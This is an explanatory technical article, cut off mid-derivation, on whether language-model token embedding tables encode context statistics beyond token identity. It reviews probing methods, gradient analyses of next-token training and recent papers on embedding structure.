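# Do the token embeddings learned by language models encode context as well as token identity?

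## What is a token embedding, and what would it mean for one to encode context?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols that the model treats as single units. The network works on numbers, so it stores one learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. This vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, is the token's embedding. It is the same wherever the token occurs, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

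Training sets the values in the vector using a lot of text, in which "bank" appears in some contexts far more often than in others. The resulting vector could be an arbitrary label that only distinguishes "bank" from other tokens, or it could reflect those contexts, so that tokens that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.

### From a sentence to a set of scores

A typical tokenizer cuts the sentence "The cat ran quickly." into five tokens (The, cat, ran, quickly and the full stop) and replaces each with its ID, a number that gives its place in the vocabulary. A word's token usually includes the space before it, so "ran" has different IDs with and without a space in front, and "Ran" has another. The IDs don't indicate that the three tokens look alike.

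The model then looks up each ID in its input embedding table. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, write this step as a matrix product. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $d$ numbers per vector, the table is a matrix $W^E$ with $d$ rows and $V$ columns. Token $\alpha$ corresponds to a "one-hot" vector $e_\alpha$, which has a 1 in the position of $\alpha$ and zeros elsewhere, and the product $W^E e_\alpha$ is the token's column. In practice, programs store the table with one row per token and copy out the row instead of multiplying. The table can be large. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, gives a size of 537 million parameters for a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

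Each copied row starts a residual stream, the running vector at one position of the text. At first, the vector at "ran" is only the input embedding of "ran", except that some older models, such as GPT-2, also add a vector for the position. A stack of layers then updates the stream, and each layer has two parts. The attention part computes, for every position, a weighted sum of information from that position and the ones before it, and adds the result to the stream there. The feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately and adds its output as well. After the first attention step, the vector at "ran" is a contextual representation, because it also depends on "The cat" and would have different values in "The dog ran".

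After the last layer adds its part, the vector at "ran" is the final hidden state, which the model uses to predict the next token. Yao and colleagues write it as $g(X)$, where $X$ is the input so far. A second matrix, $W^U$, holds an output embedding for every token (many papers call it the unembedding). A candidate token's score is the dot product of its output embedding with $g(X)$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training adjusts all the weights, including both embedding matrices, to raise the probability of the token that came next, here "quickly".

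Some models use the same table for input and output. According to Shravan, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 have tied embeddings like this, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 are untied, meaning they learn two separate tables. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that tied tables resemble the output tables of comparable untied models more than the input tables, so a result about a tied model may not hold for the input table of an untied one.

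### Two claims about context

An input embedding depends only on the token, so it is the same in every sentence that contains that token. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) point out in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* that embedding tables consist of weights rather than activations, so the relations in them do not depend on any specific input text. Once we know that the token is "ran", its embedding adds zero bits of information about the occurrence context, which is the particular text around this use of it. This is true by construction for every model with a lookup table, however well it is trained.

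Even though an embedding adds no information about context once the token is known, it still carries some, because the token itself is evidence about its surroundings. Anyone who sees "Angeles" can guess that "Los" came before. The embedding of "Angeles" carries the same evidence, because the token can be recovered from the vector. But a vector of random numbers would carry exactly as much, as long as no other token had the same one. We therefore can't distinguish an organised embedding table from a table of arbitrary labels by measuring how much information each contains. Asking whether embeddings "contain information about context" only becomes interesting when we specify what form that information takes.

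The disputed claim is about context statistics, meaning the distribution of what precedes, follows or accompanies a token across the training text. Yao and colleagues give one exact definition, which they call label signatures. The signature of order 0 for a token $\alpha$ is the probability $P(y=\nu \mid \alpha)$ of each possible target token $\nu$, given that $\alpha$ appears somewhere in the input. The signature of order $m$ is the joint distribution of the target and $m$ other input tokens, again given $\alpha$. These signatures describe $\alpha$ across the whole corpus, so one fixed vector can reflect them. "Cat" and "dog" have similar signatures because much the same words follow both. If the training gradient moves their vectors closer together for that reason, the embedding table reflects context statistics, even though neither vector contains information about the particular sentence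 being processed.

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) uses $E_v$ for the embedding of token $v$ and $\Theta_j(X)$ for the contextual representation at position $j$ of a text $X$. Only the contextual representation is written as a function of the text.

Other work uses the term "token embedding" more loosely. In *The Information of Large Language Model Geometry*, Tan, Li and Huang (2024) ask in a section heading whether a token embedding contains all the information from its preceding context, but they examine hidden states. A row in the embedding table can't contain that information, because the row for "France" is the same whether the word follows "king" or "queen". Tan and colleagues combined the openings "He is the king of" and "She is the queen of", and an empty one, with fifteen country names, and plotted the resulting vectors in two dimensions. The vectors at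 the last token separated the king sentences from the queen sentences less well than averages over all the tokens of each sentence did, and they concluded that the information is spread across tokens. This result is about contextual representations and has no bearing on what an embedding table holds, though the heading could easily suggest otherwise.

### What a table of mere labels looks like

Random vectors are a useful baseline for embeddings that encode only token identity, because each token has a distinct vector but the distances between vectors mean nothing. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For random vectors in $d$ dimensions, the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. With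 $d = 4096$, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.05 between two given tokens would be unusual, and 0.3 would be about nineteen standard deviations from the mean.

Even in a table of random embeddings, every vector has a nearest neighbour. Among 130,000 random vectors of this size, the cosine between a vector and its nearest neighbour is typically about 0.07. A list of neighbours is therefore weak evidence unless the cosines are well above 0.07 or the neighbours plainly have something in common.

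Real tables also need their mean vector subtracted before the comparison is fair. Shravan measured the average cosine over pairs of tokens in six trained models and found values from 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3 to 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M, where a random table would average almost exactly zero. Most likely, the vectors share a common offset, which makes all tokens look somewhat alike whether or not they are related. Shravan also notes that earlier work on word vectors traced the shared directions largely to word frequency. With the mean subtracted, the five nearest neighbours of "run" in DeepSeek-V3 were all variants of "run" that differed in capitals, spacing or a leading punctuation mark. The model receives IDs, not letters, so it had no direct information about how these tokens are spelled. The similarity of their vectors must come from how the training text uses them.

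Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Kozlowski and colleagues built directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, using ten pairs of antonyms for each. They then scored 301 words on each scale by taking the cosine between the word's vector and the scale's direction. Three principal components accounted for between 40 and 55 percent of the variance in the 28 scores. If the vectors had been random and each scale had used different antonyms, three components would have accounted for about a sixth.

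Several groups have trained language models with input embeddings that only identify the token. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) describes models that receive a frozen 16-bit binary code for each of 65,536 tokens, just enough bits to give each token a unique code. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) applies the approach to models of about 1.7 billion parameters and keeps a full, trainable output table. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025), a model whose frozen input vectors came from random black-and-white noise still converged, but significantly more slowly. The paper concludes that a model can learn without semantic structure in the input table. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether trained embeddings encode context, because a model may well put information into a trainable table that it could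 have built in later layers.

### Testing on held-out tokens

Two kinds of result would show that a trained embedding table goes beyond the baseline. The first is that, across many pairs of tokens, those that appear in more similar contexts in the corpus tend to have closer embeddings. The second is that a predictor trained to identify some property from the embeddings of one set of tokens also works on tokens left out of its training.

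The tool for the second kind is a probe, a small supervised model that takes a vector and predicts a property, such as whether the token is a noun. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant and picks the label with the highest score. Probes can memorise their training labels. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear yes/no classifier can reproduce any labelling of 4,097 random vectors. A perfect score on its training tokens may therefore show only that the tokens have different vectors.

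Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure the problem. A control task gives every word type a random label and keeps that label for all its occurrences. In the paper's opening example, the real labels for "The cat ran quickly ." are parts of speech, and the control labels are 10, 37, 10, 15 and 3. In "The dog ran after !", "The" and "ran" have the label 10 again. Since the labels are arbitrary, a probe can get them right only by learning them word by word. Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using newspaper text and 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the control labels. A probe with one hidden layer scored almost the same on the real tags, 97.3 percent, but it also scored 92.8 percent on the control labels. Hewitt and Liang call the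 difference between a probe's two scores selectivity, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it as the check on a probe's accuracy.

Some papers criticize this check. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a learned prompt that makes the language model itself output the labels. This method scored 74.48 percent on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech, although other tests in the paper had suggested it was the most selective probe compared. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors, counting the bits that the probe itself adds. According to the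 paper, this avoids the tuning of probe settings that selectivity requires.

An embedding table allows a simpler safeguard. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can do no better than chance at the control task on word types absent from the training set. Each token has exactly one vector in the table, so it is enough to split the vocabulary, train the probe on one part and test it on the other. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) used such a split to probe for spelling, a property of the token that does not vary with the sentence.

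Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained a probe to predict whether a token contains a given letter. They used about 80 percent of the tokens for training and held out the rest, keeping forms of the same word, such as "walk" and "walked", on the same side of the split so that the probe could not rely on having seen a related form. The probe reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 93.70 on the embeddings of GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and 48.36, about chance, on random vectors. The probe was nonlinear and could surely have memorised its training tokens, but this would not have helped it on the held-out ones.

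The random control is still worth running. When Kaushal and Mahowald tested whether a probe could tell if one token is a substring of another, it scored 86.56 on GPT-J's embeddings and 70.03 on random vectors. Some short strings occur inside many words, and a probe can learn which ones without using any structure in the embedding table. The embeddings' advantage would have looked more than twice as large against a baseline of 50 as it did against the random vectors.

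Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested a harder task, which was to identify the letter at a given position in the token. They ran ten rounds, holding out a different tenth of the tokens each time. Their probe identified the first letter correctly more than 80 percent of the time in three of four models, and did worse at each later position. They used a nonlinear probe because a linear one could not extract the letters. The two results are compatible, since a vector may encode that a word has a "y" without encoding where, but they are a reason not to treat "the embedding encodes spelling" as a yes-or-no matter.

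Spelling is a useful test of whether embeddings encode context because the letters never enter the model, so any information about them in the embeddings must have come from the training text. Kaushal and Mahowald traced part of this information to grammar. About 12 percent of English words contain a "y", but 85 percent of adverbs do, and adverbs appear in recognisable contexts. A probe given only grammatical features, with no embeddings, predicted spelling much better than the random control, though not as well as a probe given GPT-J's embeddings. They suggest that some of the remaining information comes from tokenizers, which split related strings differently in different texts.

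## How does next-token prediction write context statistics into an input embedding?

The simplest language model consists of the two embedding tables with no layers between them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) starts its analysis of small transformers (networks built from the attention and feed-forward layers described above) with this model. The model scores every possible next token directly against the input embedding of the current one. Information can't move between positions, so the prediction after "ran" is the same whatever came before "ran". The best the model can do is reproduce the bigram statistics, meaning how often each token directly follows each other token. Its matrix of scores, $W^U W^E$, then approximates the logarithms of those frequencies.

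The approximation is usually rough because a table of scores for every pair among 60,000 tokens would have 3.6 billion entries, while two embedding tables with 1,024 numbers per vector have about 123 million in total. The model can approximate the scores best by giving similar vectors to tokens that have similar successors.

Larger models still contain the same product. Every layer only adds to the residual stream, so part of the final score is still the input embedding multiplied by the output table. Elhage and colleagues call this the direct path. The layers of a large model also predict some of what follows each token, in particular what follows from general rules of grammar. The direct path then often supplies bigrams that those rules don't cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

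### The push on a single embedding

Training changes an embedding in small steps, and on the direct path we can work out each step exactly. Let $w_\alpha$ be the input embedding of the current token $\alpha$ and $u_\nu$ the output embedding of the token $\nu$ that came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to $\nu$:

$$\ell = -\,u_\nu\cdot w_\alpha + \log\sum_\mu e^{\,u_\mu\cdot w_\alpha}.$$

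Gradient descent moves $w_\alpha$ in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_\alpha} = u_\nu - \sum_\mu p(\mu\mid\alpha)\,u_\mu .$$

Each occurrence of $\alpha$ therefore pulls its embedding towards the output embedding of the token that came next, and pushes it away from the average output embedding, weighted by the model's own predictions. Averaged over the corpus, the movement is

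$$\frac{dw_\alpha}{dt} = r_\alpha\sum_\nu\big[P(\nu\mid\alpha)-p(\nu\mid\alpha)\big]\,u_\nu ,$$

where $r_\alpha$ is the share of positions that hold $\alpha$, $P(\nu\mid\alpha)$ is how often $\nu$ really follows $\alpha$, and $p(\nu\mid\alpha)$ is the model's prediction. The movement stops once the predictions match the frequencies. Yao and colleagues call the distribution $P(\nu\mid\alpha)$ the next-token signature of $\alpha$.

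A corpus of four sentences shows the effect: "the cat ran", "the cat slept", "the dog ran" and "the dog slept". Suppose the embeddings have two entries and the output embeddings are (3, 1) for "ran", (1, 1) for "slept", (−1, 0) for "cat", (0, −2) for "dog" and (−3, 0) for "the". Training pushes each token's input embedding in the direction of the average output embedding of its successors, minus the average over all tokens weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. If the input embeddings start out very small, the model at first gives all five tokens nearly the same probability, and the subtracted average is close to zero because the five output embeddings add up to zero. "Ran" and "slept" each follow "cat" once, so the push on "cat" is about (2, 1), the midpoint of their output embeddings. "Dog" has the same successors and gets the same push. "The" is followed equally often by "cat"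 and "dog" and gets about (−0.5, −1).

Let "cat" start at (0.01, −0.02) and "dog" at (−0.02, 0.01). These vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.8. After a step that adds a tenth of the push to each, they are at (0.21, 0.08) and (0.18, 0.11), and their cosine is 0.98. The difference between them hasn't changed, but it is now small compared with the step they share. If the two vectors had started a hundred times longer, the same step would have changed their directions only slightly, which is one reason the starting scale matters so much below.

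The same reasoning extends to tokens whose successors only partly overlap. At the start of training, the output embeddings are random and therefore nearly at right angles to each other. The dot product of the pulls on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is then roughly proportional to $\sum_\nu P(\nu\mid\alpha)P(\nu\mid\beta)$, which measures how much their successors overlap. The distances between the embeddings begin to copy the distances between the successor distributions. A rare token gets a shorter push than a common one with the same successors, because $r_\alpha$ is smaller, but the push has the same direction. (The output embeddings move at the same time, pulled by the tokens that come before them.)

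The tokens before a given token don't affect this push. "Los" usually comes before "Angeles", but on the direct path the embedding of "Angeles" depends only on the tokens that come after it. Information about earlier words can reach the input table only through the layers.

### Pushes that depend on several tokens

To study what the layers contribute, Yao and colleagues first analyse a small feed-forward network. It adds up the embeddings of $L$ input tokens, applies a function $\sigma$ to every entry of the sum and compares the result with the output embeddings:

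$$f(X)=W^U\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L}w_{x_i}\Big).$$

The order of the inputs makes no difference, and the network predicts a single target $y$ from all of them together.

Take two inputs and let $\sigma(z)=z+z^2$, whose slope is $1+2z$. When $\alpha$ appears together with $\beta$ and the target is $\nu$, the pull on the embedding of $\alpha$ is $(1+2w_\alpha+2w_\beta)\odot u_\nu$, where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Averaged over all the examples that contain $\alpha$, this becomes

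$$\sum_\nu P(\nu\mid\alpha)\,(1+2w_\alpha)\odot u_\nu\;+\;2\sum_{\nu,\beta}P(\nu,\beta\mid\alpha)\,w_\beta\odot u_\nu .$$

The probabilities in the first sum are the order-0 label signature of $\alpha$, and those in the second are its order-1 label signature. More generally, Yao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if $\sigma$ is a polynomial of degree $K$, the pull splits into one term for each order from 0 to the smaller of $L-1$ and $K-1$.

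The part of the gradient that comes from the model's own predictions also contains statistics on which tokens appear with $\alpha$, regardless of the target. The paper sets these aside because they are the same for every token when the inputs are drawn independently, as in most of its artificial tasks. They differ between tokens in ordinary text, where the words around "pond" are not the words around "loan", so the theory covers only part of what could shape a real model's embedding table.

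In the formula above, the order-1 term contains an extra factor $w_\beta$, and each further order adds at least one more. If the embeddings start very small, the higher-order terms are therefore very small too. Yao and colleagues let each entry start with a standard deviation of $d^{-\gamma}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $\gamma$ is more than ½. They show that the order-$m$ term is then about $d^{-m\gamma}$ times the size of the order-0 term. With $d=128$ and $\gamma=0.8$, for example, each additional order shrinks the term by a factor of about 49. So at first, an embedding moves almost entirely according to which targets accompany its token. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, had already shown that the target distribution dominates in this way.

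The suppression fades as the embeddings grow. Once they are large, the highest power of $\sigma$ dominates each order's term, so all the terms grow at the same rate. Yao and colleagues show that the highest order then has the largest coefficient, provided that $K$ is large compared with $L$. They call the progression from targets alone to targets combined with more and more context the Context Staircase. The lower orders remain throughout, since summing an order-1 signature over the context token gives the order-0 signature.

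The proof doesn't fully cover most of the networks in which the paper demonstrates the staircase, so the evidence for the staircase in those networks comes from the experiments. They use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 0 or 1 however small the input is, so making the embeddings smaller doesn't make the push less dependent on the other tokens. The paper treats ReLU as approximately polynomial near zero and leaves out the approximation error. The late-stage result has a similar gap, because it needs large embeddings and the approximation holds only within a limited range.

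### Modular addition by hand

Modular addition makes the difference between the orders easy to see, because changing one number in the task can remove all the information at order 0. The network receives two whole numbers and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed modulus. With inputs from 1 to 4, there are four equally likely partners for each number:

| Input | Remainders with partners 1, 2, 3, 4 (modulus 2) | Shares of 0, 1 | Remainders with partners 1, 2, 3, 4 (modulus 3) | Shares of 0, 1, 2 |
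|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | ½, ½ | 2, 0, 1, 2 | ¼, ¼, ½ |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 0, 1, 2, 0 | ½, ¼, ¼ |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 2, 0, 1 | ¼, ½, ¼ |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 2, 0, 1, 2 | ¼, ¼, ½ |

The columns of shares are the order-0 signatures. With modulus 2, all four numbers have the same signature, so the order-0 push is also the same and can't separate odd from even, the only distinction the task requires. Odd and even numbers first differ at order 1. When the input is 1, the possible pairs of partner and remainder are (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 0) and (4, 1), and when it is 2 they are (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 0). These two lists have no pair in common, while the lists for 1 and 3 are identical.

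With modulus 3, the order-0 signatures already differ. Those of 1 and 2 have a cosine of 5/6, so the early push begins to separate the two inputs. Only 1 and 4 share a signature, and they are interchangeable in this task because both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The two moduli give different results because, when the modulus divides the number of inputs, every remainder is equally common among the partners, so every input has an even spread of targets.

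Yao and colleagues tested this with inputs from 1 to 20 and a range of moduli. They recorded how many epochs, or passes through the training data, the network took to get 95 percent of its training pairs right. It needed thousands of epochs with moduli 4, 5, 10 and 20, which all divide 20, but typically only a few hundred with the others. The slow moduli include small and large ones, so the number of possible answers doesn't explain the delay. These results show how fast the network fits the training pairs, not how well it generalises.

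### How the embeddings change during training

In their simplest experiment, Yao and colleagues chose the order-0 signature in advance. They combined one token with every pair of 51 other tokens and drew the target for each of these 2,601 sequences at random from a fixed distribution. They repeated this with a uniform, a normal, a Poisson and an exponential distribution. After 200 epochs, they compared the token's embedding with the output embeddings and turned the scores into probabilities. In all four cases, these probabilities closely matched the chosen distribution. Because they set the distribution themselves, the match is evidence of causation and not only correlation.

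In ordinary addition, the embeddings form a second pattern later in training. With inputs from 1 to 40, the targets for the number $a$ are spread evenly over the 40 values from $a+1$ to $a+40$. Two numbers $a$ and $b$ share $40-|a-b|$ of these targets, so the cosine between their order-0 signatures is $1-|a-b|/40$, which is 0.975 for neighbours and 0.025 for 1 and 40. After 100 epochs, the embeddings lay along a smooth line in numerical order, as these cosines suggest. By epoch 1,100, the odd numbers had moved away from the even ones. The order-1 signature can produce this split, but the order-0 signature can't, because it places 7 closer to 8 than to 9. The split appeared even though the order-0 signatures were already enough for the task.

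Other operations gave different early patterns, which again matched the signatures. For multiplication of the numbers from 1 to 20, the embeddings grouped numbers that differ only by factors of two, such as 3, 6 and 12.

Yao and colleagues then trained the network on modular addition with 40 inputs and a modulus of 40, so that order 0 carried no information. After 100 epochs, the network had not learned the task, and the embeddings of all the numbers pointed in almost the same direction. The embeddings later spread out into a ring on which neighbouring numbers differed by 19, one of the periodic patterns common in networks trained on this task. Other random starting values led to visibly different arrangements, each of which matched a different component of the same order-1 signature. So the data limited the possible arrangements but did not determine which one appeared.

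The match with order 1 involves some fitting. An order-1 signature is a matrix, so it has to be reduced to a vector to be compared with an embedding. The researchers did this with one weight per possible partner, choosing the weights separately at each checkpoint to make the match as close as possible. They tested the weights on pairs of numbers left out of the fitting, but this is a weaker check than holding out whole tokens because each number still appeared in other pairs used to fit the weights.

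Another experiment tested Theorem 1's limit on the order. The researchers replaced ReLU with the power $z^K$ and trained networks to add sequences of two, three or four numbers modulo 50. Only the signature of the highest order, $L-1$, distinguishes the numbers in this task, and according to the theorem it enters the gradient only if $K \ge L$. Networks that met this condition succeeded, while those with a smaller $K$ learned nothing and the embeddings of all their numbers collapsed into one direction.

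This agrees with the theorem, but there is a simpler explanation. When $K$ is smaller than $L$, the score for each answer is a sum of terms that each depend on fewer than $L$ of the inputs. Averaged over all sequences, such a score is no higher for the correct answer than for the incorrect ones, so no embeddings would let the network get every sequence right, however it was trained.

### Whether the structure helps

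If signatures contain what a task requires, a network that starts with them should learn faster. Yao and colleagues computed the order-1 signature of each number in the modular addition task, reduced it with random weights, projected the result into the embedding space and kept these vectors fixed. The network learned much faster than one with a trainable input table. This is less surprising given that the vectors in effect already contained the addition table. Raising a number by one moves all its answers up by one, so each number's reduced signature is the same list of random weights, rotated one place further than the previous number's.

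Fixed random vectors also did better than trainable embeddings early in training. The random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so the network can distinguish the numbers from the beginning. The first updates to a trainable table contained almost no information for distinguishing the numbers. Learning simple statistics before complex ones was therefore a disadvantage at first on this task.

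Structured embeddings also don't guarantee that a model can solve its task. Yao and colleagues trained a model with attention but no feed-forward layer on modular addition. Its embeddings again took on a clear structure from the order-1 signatures, but the model couldn't solve the task because it had no way to turn those vectors into sums.

In some tasks, however, simple statistics are enough to find the right answer. Suppose a model reads a symbol and two numbers from 1 to 10, and has to return the larger number if the symbol is $a$ and the smaller if it is $b$. Yao and colleagues show that adding up the order-0 signatures of the three tokens gives the right answer. For the input $a$, 3, 7, the two numbers together add 0.6 to the score of 3, 0.6 to the score of 7, and 0.1 to the score of any other answer. Large answers are more common when $a$ is present, so its signature adds 0.13 to the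 score of 7 and 0.05 to that of 3. The model should therefore return 7, which scores 0.73, while 3 scores 0.65. If the symbol is $b$, 3 scores 0.75 and 7 scores 0.67. The correct output depends on the context, although each signature is a fixed property of its token. These statistics are sufficient for the task, but a trained model may solve it in another way.

### How attention weights the signal

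Attention gives a token's embedding a connection to targets that don't come directly after it. Suppose that a model predicts "fish" and, at that position, attends to "pond" several words earlier. The vector for "pond" contributed to the prediction, so the gradient changes it. Yao and colleagues derive the update for a model with a single attention layer that predicts from the last position. The part that passes through the content that attention copies is

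$$L\,r_\alpha\,\big(W^U W^{OV}\big)^{\top}\big(\varphi_\alpha\odot\psi_\alpha\big).$$

Here $\varphi_\alpha$ is the order-0 label signature, $\psi_\alpha(\nu)$ is the average attention that $\alpha$ receives when the target is $\nu$, and $W^{OV}$ is the matrix that attention applies to what it copies. The update has the same form as the one on the direct path, except that it weights each target by the attention $\alpha$ receives.

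An embedding also influences where the model attends, which adds two more parts to the update. These parts depend on the target and one or two other tokens at particular positions, so word order now affects the update, which it could not do in the feed-forward network.

One experiment used sequences of eight tokens to isolate the effect of attention. Each sequence contained one relevant number from 11 to 20 and seven irrelevant numbers from 21 to 60, and the model was trained to predict whether the relevant number was odd or even. At first, attention was spread almost evenly over all eight tokens. During training, attention on the irrelevant tokens fell to nearly zero and their embeddings almost stopped changing, while the embeddings of the relevant numbers grew quickly and split into an odd group and an even group.

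In this model, a token's embedding can reflect only the contexts where the model used the token. A full transformer also has the direct path, which attention doesn't control, so the embedding of every token in the training text gets at least the gradient from predicting the tokens that follow it.

### A language-model run

A full transformer combines these routes. Their contributions to the final hidden state add up, so the gradient for an embedding is also a sum, with one part from the direct path and one from each attention and feed-forward layer. Yao and colleagues argue that early in training, the feed-forward layer at a position receives little besides the current token's embedding, and so adds more next-token statistics. Once attention has mixed in enough from earlier positions, the feed-forward layers can contribute higher-order statistics. This suggests that an embedding table should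 first resemble the next-token signatures and then take on structure that depends on other words in the context.

To check this, they trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, including web pages, Wikipedia, code and mathematics. The model has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and a vocabulary of 60,416 tokens. For each pair of the 200 most frequent suitable tokens, they computed the cosine between the two embeddings and the cosine between the two next-token signatures. They then measured the correlation between these two sets of cosines throughout training. The correlation began near zero, rose rapidly to a peak early in training, then declined gradually to a stable level above zero.

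We would expect the rise from the direct-path gradient. The decline fits the staircase, but it also fits Elhage and colleagues' account of the direct path. As the layers take over the more regular part of next-token prediction, the embeddings may no longer need to match the full successor distribution. The decline alone can't show that information about other context words has replaced the successor information.

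Yao and colleagues adapted the order-1 signature to running text. For each token $\alpha$, it records how often each token $\nu$ comes next when another token $\beta$ has appeared earlier in the text. Using some of the 200 tokens, they fitted a weight for each $\beta$ and a linear readout to predict the cosines between embeddings, then tested the predictions on pairs of held-out tokens. The error on these pairs fell quickly and stayed low for the rest of training, so the probe can't have just memorised the table.

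Still, it is hard to tell from this how much the extra context word contributes. Some tokens, such as commas, appear earlier in almost every long text. If the probe put most of its weight on one of them, it would largely recover the ordinary next-token signature. Comparing it with a probe fitted to the next-token signatures in the same way would show the difference, but the paper doesn't report one. Low error is also easy to achieve when the cosines vary little, so the error would have to be compared with their spread.

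The result is also limited to 200 tokens, about 0.3 percent of the vocabulary, which receive the most updates and have the most reliable statistics. We can't tell from this run whether the embedding of a rare name develops the same way. The language-model evidence is also correlational, whereas in the small experiments the researchers chose the target distributions. They could have tested for causation in the language model by changing what follows a particular token in the training text and checking whether its embedding moved as predicted.

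A starting scale with $\gamma$ above ½ is not unusual. GPT-2's input embeddings started with a standard deviation of 0.02, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.59 for vectors of 768 numbers. A more serious difficulty is that the 0.7-billion-parameter model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, whereas the feed-forward network in the theorem does not. After rescaling, small embeddings no longer mean small inputs to the layers, so the argument that small embeddings suppress the higher orders doesn't carry over as it stands. The model's optimiser, AdamW, also adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, while the theory assumes plain gradient descent. The paper is a preprint from August 2026, and its language-model evidence comes from a single run.

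Yao and colleagues also projected the next-token signatures from the 36-billion-token corpus into two dimensions, without using any embeddings. Number tokens lay along a curve in roughly numerical order, and the days of the week formed a circle. Colours, countries, family roles and programming languages formed separate groups. An embedding table that only copied these signatures would therefore look organised by meaning. A trained table could get its organisation this way, though it may also acquire it in other ways.

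### Evidence from another group

The closest independent test comes from *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which also calculates how early gradients change a transformer's weights. It finds that the weights can be built from three kinds of corpus statistics. The first is the bigram statistics. The second measures how similar the text before one token is to the text before another, so interchangeable words such as "happy" and "sad" score highly. The third records which tokens appear anywhere earlier in the text, and connects "fish" with "pond" and "lake".

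These statistics enter the weights at different speeds. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the bigram term in the output matrix has a coefficient of $s\eta$. The matrix that transforms what attention copies combines bigram and context statistics, with a coefficient of about $(s\eta)^2/2$. For the matrix that determines where attention goes, the coefficient is about $(s\eta)^4/8$. When $s\eta$ is 0.02, the coefficients are 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002. So the model learns simple successor statistics first, as Yao and colleagues also found through a different derivation.

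Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer attention model trained on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. With a small learning rate, the cosine similarity between the predicted and learned weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 epochs. With a learning rate ten times larger, the weights moved further from their initial values, and the loss fell from 8.00, the value for guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, to 5.35. In this run, the cosine similarities were still at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100.

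This supports the general idea that early training copies corpus statistics into the weights, but the model has no input embeddings to learn. Each word enters as a one-hot vector, and the statistics appear in later matrices. Yao and colleagues point out that this work leaves the development of the embedding table largely unexplored.

A second experiment comes closer because it used Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with ordinary learned embeddings and starting values that weren't chosen to suit either theory. Im and colleagues fed saved checkpoints of the model one token at a time, collected the vector after each layer and compared the similarities between tokens with those predicted from the corpus. Early in training, the two matched very closely at every layer. The match later weakened, beginning with the earlier layers, as the model learned more than these simple associations.

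Even these vectors had already passed through at least one layer, so their organisation may not have come from the table. When Im and colleagues left out the feed-forward part's contribution, the results changed little except at the first layer. They take this to mean that the first feed-forward part itself maps tokens to vectors with the predicted structure. If so, some of the context statistics that seem to belong to a token's embedding would come from the first layer. The comparison also used a combination of context and bigram statistics rather than the next-token signatures that the direct path should write into the table. Pythia's checkpoints include the input table at many stages of training, so anyone could measure its correlation with those signatures without training a new model.

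## What do output embeddings record, and what changes when one table serves both ends?

On the direct path, training fits a token's input embedding to the tokens that follow it. The model uses the output embedding only to score how likely the token is to come next, so training fits that embedding to the text that comes before the token.

Much the same words follow "Angeles" and "Francisco", so the direct path pushes their input embeddings in similar directions. But their output embeddings need to differ, because "Angeles" comes after "Los" and "Francisco" after "San", and a model with similar output embeddings for the two would mix them up. "A" and "an" appear in similar places but come before different words, which favors similar output embeddings and different input embeddings.

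### The push on an output embedding

Let $g(X)$ be the final hidden state after the text $X$, and let $\nu$ be the token that came next. With the same loss as before, each position in the training text moves the output embedding $u_\mu$ of every token $\mu$ in the vocabulary in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_\mu}=\big(1_{\mu=\nu}-p(\mu\mid X)\big)\,g(X),$$

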